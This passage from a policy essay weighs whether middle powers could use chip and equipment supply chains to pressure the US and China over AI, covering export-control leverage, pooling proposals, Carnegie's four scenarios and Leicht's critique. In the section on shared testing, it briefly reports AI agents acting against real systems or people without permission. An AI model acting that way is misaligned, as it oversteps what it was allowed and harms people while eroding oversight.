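A cut-off would stop growth without removing the chips companies already have. At the recent growth rate of 3.3 times a year, a year without new chips would leave the world with about 30 percent of the compute it would otherwise have, and two years with about 9 percent. But American data centers held roughly 12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A tenth of them, running for 100 days at 40 percent of top speed, could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is some 4,000 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty and several times what the largest recent models probably took. Better algorithms would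 also let developers achieve more with the same chips.

Publishing the penalties in advance would make this worse, since both countries could build up stocks before crossing a line. Earlier work by the same writers predicted that the superpowers would develop domestic supply chains within a handful of years. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. Customers can also adapt quickly. When Japan tightened controls in 2019 on three chipmaking chemicals that South Korea needed, Korean companies kept their factories running, found other suppliers and began making more at home.

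The suppliers also depend on the United States, the country they would be pressing. The light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from a subsidiary in San Diego, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea use American equipment and design software. Under its foreign direct product rules, the US government claims authority over some goods made abroad with American technology. It used this power in 2020 to make TSMC stop supplying the Chinese company Huawei. The rules could not force ASML to sell to an American factory, but they could stop it from selling to others, and the US government could also withhold the parts ASML needs.

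Using ASML as leverage is also awkward because most of the chips that American AI companies use are made in Taiwan. To hurt those companies, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying another middle power. It could instead make TSMC promise not to serve American customers, but those customers bring in about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue.

Security is probably the biggest constraint. The United States has treaties to defend Japan, South Korea, Germany and the Netherlands, and it supplies most of Taiwan's weapons. If Taiwan's government cut off American chip companies, it would give up the main reason many Americans have for defending the island.

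Governments have already used part of this leverage against China. ASML has never shipped its most advanced machines there, and American rules keep out most of the best chips. Restrictions on memory, chemicals and machine repairs would still matter, and the United States might welcome them. But a group that pressed only China would be helping the United States win the race, even if its members didn't intend to.

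Recent disputes show that threats to restrict supplies can work, at least for a country that can withstand the consequences. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare-earth metals and magnets, which American carmakers and arms makers need. In the truces that followed, the United States lifted or suspended some of its own export controls. That autumn the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of Nexperia chips from the company's Chinese factory, European carmakers ran short, and within two months the Dutch government had suspended its order taking control.

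### Pooling computers, tests and purchases

The think tanks mostly want middle powers to use their industries to protect themselves. Brookings warns that treating chip supplies "as instruments of pressure" would invite the confrontation a sensible strategy should avoid. It recommends "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan, South Korea and others keep their own capacity in a few important areas and continue to buy American and Chinese technology for the rest. They would share large training runs, computing centers, testing and some data, and companies in each country would build their own products on this shared base.

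Governments would hold the arrangement together by making binding promises to buy from each other's companies, which would give those companies income to borrow against and data to learn from. The Brookings proposal would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and similar systems, where buyers care more about who controls the technology than about its price. Competing with China on ordinary industrial robots would be hopeless, since China installed 54 percent of the world's new ones in 2024.

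*Capability club*, a proposal from the European Council on Foreign Relations, would have the EU lead a similar group with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would share research and access to their computing centers. They would also offer AI to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026), from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, likewise favors small groups of trusted partners with complementary strengths over attempts at full independence.

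Brookings estimates that a serious effort in industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars, while the most likely European and national funds could provide tens of billions. Such an effort would also still depend on the United States. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings considers promising, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export law.

A few authors think middle powers should build a frontier model together. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes this as feasible if they combine their compute, talent and data. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Tom Reed in June 2026 that it would cost around $500 billion over four years and need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips. Those chips would provide more than twice the computing power now located outside the United States and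 China. Leicht thinks the countries could afford it but probably won't do it, because no finance ministry would want to pay its share and the United States could withhold the chips and the coding tools.

Such a model would give its owners independence without restraining anyone else. It could also increase the risk of disaster. In the earlier example, where two leading states each carry a 10 percent risk, a third developer with the same risk would raise the total from 20.6 percent to about 28.5 percent. The model would reduce the risk only if its owners used their position to bargain for limits, or if they developed safety methods that the others adopted.

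Chatham House, a British think tank, treats pooling as one of several choices in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), according to a summary by ThinkTankWeekly. The others are specializing in part of the supply chain, aligning with one superpower, and mixing suppliers from both. The United Arab Emirates chose alignment and did fairly well, gaining access to advanced models by investing in American data centers. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state". Forethought, a research group, goes further and proposes that friendly democracies help the United States beat China, arguing that the Americans need them. This may protect the ally, but it speeds up the leading country's AI development and is close to the Vassal's Wager.

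Shared testing has more to offer countries outside the group. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, in ten test runs, of AI agents acting against real systems or people without permission, according to Schwab and colleagues. Findings like that are useful to Washington and Beijing too. However, almost none of the evaluation bodies in the twenty jurisdictions they studied had the power to act on their findings. Governments could gain some of that power by purchasing jointly and buying only models that had passed a common test. They could also cooperate on cyber defense, where Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier crises that middle powers are stronger together.

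### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much leverage middle powers have will depend on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sets out four scenarios, based on how fast the best systems improve and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

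In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the leaders are far ahead. One company or a few build systems that others cannot copy, and the United States limits who may use them. A country that makes something the leaders need can demand continued access in return, so supply leverage is most valuable in this scenario. But a government cannot easily use its chip industry both to get American models and to stop them, as the superintelligence treaty would have it do. Most governments would probably choose access.

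Tiered Access describes a large gap with slower progress. Joint bargaining over testing and access perhaps has its best chance here because, although Washington would still control the best models, other countries would have time to organize and new chips would matter for longer. It is also the scenario that would give both superpowers time to replace foreign suppliers.

*Transform or Die* suggests that AI would progress quickly and that cheap models would stay close behind the leading ones. A country would then depend less on American permission and more on how quickly its own economy and defenses could adapt. Pressure on the United States and China could still slow the development of the newest systems, but it would do little about models already in circulation, which many other countries could run and improve.

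If progress is slow and the gap between leading AI systems and the rest is small, as Adopt for Advantage implies, countries gain most by using AI well. Their leverage over the chip supply is worth less, because older chips and open models are good enough for most purposes. They also have less reason to use that leverage, because a disaster that only the newest systems could cause is further off.

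Winter-Levy and his co-authors advise governments to acquire leverage in the supply chain anyway, because it is useful in almost every future and most useful in the worst ones. This is sensible advice for a country that wants to protect itself, but the skeptics have a strong case that such leverage could not also restrain the United States and China.

### Dependence and division

Some skeptics doubt that middle powers can act as a group at all. In The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller countries already rely dangerously on the great powers, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. This is a serious problem for any plan based on pressure, because the countries with the most to fear from the two powers are often the least able to risk offending them. If their dependence is growing, waiting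 also weakens their position.

Divisions among middle powers make it harder for them to press the United States and China. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers to unite or find themselves "on the menu". Nine months later the response was patchy, according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Many countries in the global south never liked the old American-led order that Carney regretted losing, and Brazil, India and South Africa saw no reason to follow Canada. Dye (2026), in *The Chances for a "Middle Powers" Strategic Alignment Don't Look Good*, argues from history that these countries lack a shared ideology to hold them together. They differ just as widely on AI rules. ECFR found most middle powers uninterested in joint governance, so its proposed club would start with development.

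The United States may object even to a cooperative group of states. Brookings notes that in a draft letter to countries in American-led AI initiatives, the State Department objects to "duplicative initiatives" without mentioning China, so the phrase could cover a group made up only of American allies.

### Leicht's critique and the replies to it

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* contains the most detailed criticism of the whole approach. He thinks safety campaigners have treated middle powers as a tool for changing American AI development, a strategy that was always doubtful and no longer works. He argues that if EU rules became burdensome, American companies would ask their government to intervene. In his view, the United Nations cannot restrain a great power that objects, and no American government would let foreigners decide what the country does with AI. He does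 not expect a Democratic president to be much more willing to allow this.

Leicht praises the Conjecture and ControlAI plan for honestly describing what stopping the superpowers would take. But he thinks it could never attract enough governments, because it offers no way to back down and any member that deserted the others would gain a great deal. His point about desertion is stronger for some goods than for others. If South Korea's two memory companies stopped selling to American firms, their American competitor Micron could fill part of the gap, and a Korean company that broke ranks would make large profits. No other company could replace ASML, but if it stopped selling to American firms, the Netherlands would bear most of the American anger.

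He also argues that these efforts do harm, because they let American opponents describe AI safety as a foreign scheme to regulate American companies and ask governments to use scarce influence on a global cause. In his view, campaigners who back them lose credibility on issues where they could help. He would have them work instead on defenses against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, on the loss of jobs and tax revenue to American companies, and on preventing new technology from setting off wars. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) proposes that middle powers aim to lead in putting AI to good use in their economies and governments.

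The plan's supporters have a fairly good answer to the objection about national interest. They forecast that a middle power will lose its independence or its population unless somebody stops the race, however skillfully the country adopts AI. The main disagreement is over that forecast. A government that finds it convincing has reason to make very large sacrifices, while one that expects AI to be a powerful but ordinary technology does not. Most governments seem closer to the second view.

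Supporters also reply that a ban could be enforced. An article in Persuasion compares AI with nuclear weapons because both need a large, traceable industry, and notes that Western countries and similar democracies control the supply chain for chips. This is a good argument for a ban that includes the United States, but a much weaker one for a treaty that starts without it, because the United States is one of those countries.

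Leicht himself accepts that countries in the chip supply chain "have real leverage", but he calls using it economically suicidal and worries that they might try it anyway if the next few years go badly. He also thinks middle powers could one day influence how others develop AI if they first build their strength by pursuing their own interests. Schwab and colleagues are more hopeful about the near future. They agree that middle powers cannot write a binding treaty for the leading companies, but think these countries can now close gaps in their own laws and build the testing and reporting systems that a later treaty would need.

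### Demands that pressure could win

Middle powers have sometimes changed American policy by acting together. When Trump threatened to take Greenland and to impose tariffs on countries that opposed him, European governments supported Denmark and said they were ready to retaliate. Financial markets also reacted badly, and he settled for a security pact, the Hindustan Times reports. It is hard to say how much Europe and the markets each contributed. The demand was also small, since Trump only had to give up something the United States did not already have.

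A state gives in to a threat, as it joins a treaty, when refusing would leave it worse off, and it must also believe the threat. Giving up superintelligence is about the biggest concession anyone could ask of either government, so only an enormous threat would work, and carrying it out would hurt middle powers too much for the threat to be believable. Restricting chip supply is the only measure that could physically slow both countries, but for now it doesn't provide enough leverage to make either one stop.

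Smaller demands are more likely to succeed. Middle powers could ask for independent tests before release, prompt reports of serious incidents and better protection against theft of models. None of these would require either country to give up its lead, and the US Treasury secretary has said he expects to exchange testing methods with China. Developers would also find it easier to accept one test for Europe, Japan and South Korea than three different ones, and they would lose far more sales by refusing the shared test than by refusing one of the three.

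For a demand such as a common testing rule, the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would do better to restrict exports only in response to retaliation. If the United States answered the rule with tariffs or limits on chip exports, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea could together slow deliveries of equipment and memory. They would have to agree on this beforehand, because a government already under pressure will be tempted to make its own deal. The European Union has had a law since 2023 that allows it to answer economic pressure on one member with trade measures by all. Japan and South Korea have no such arrangement with the EU or with each other.
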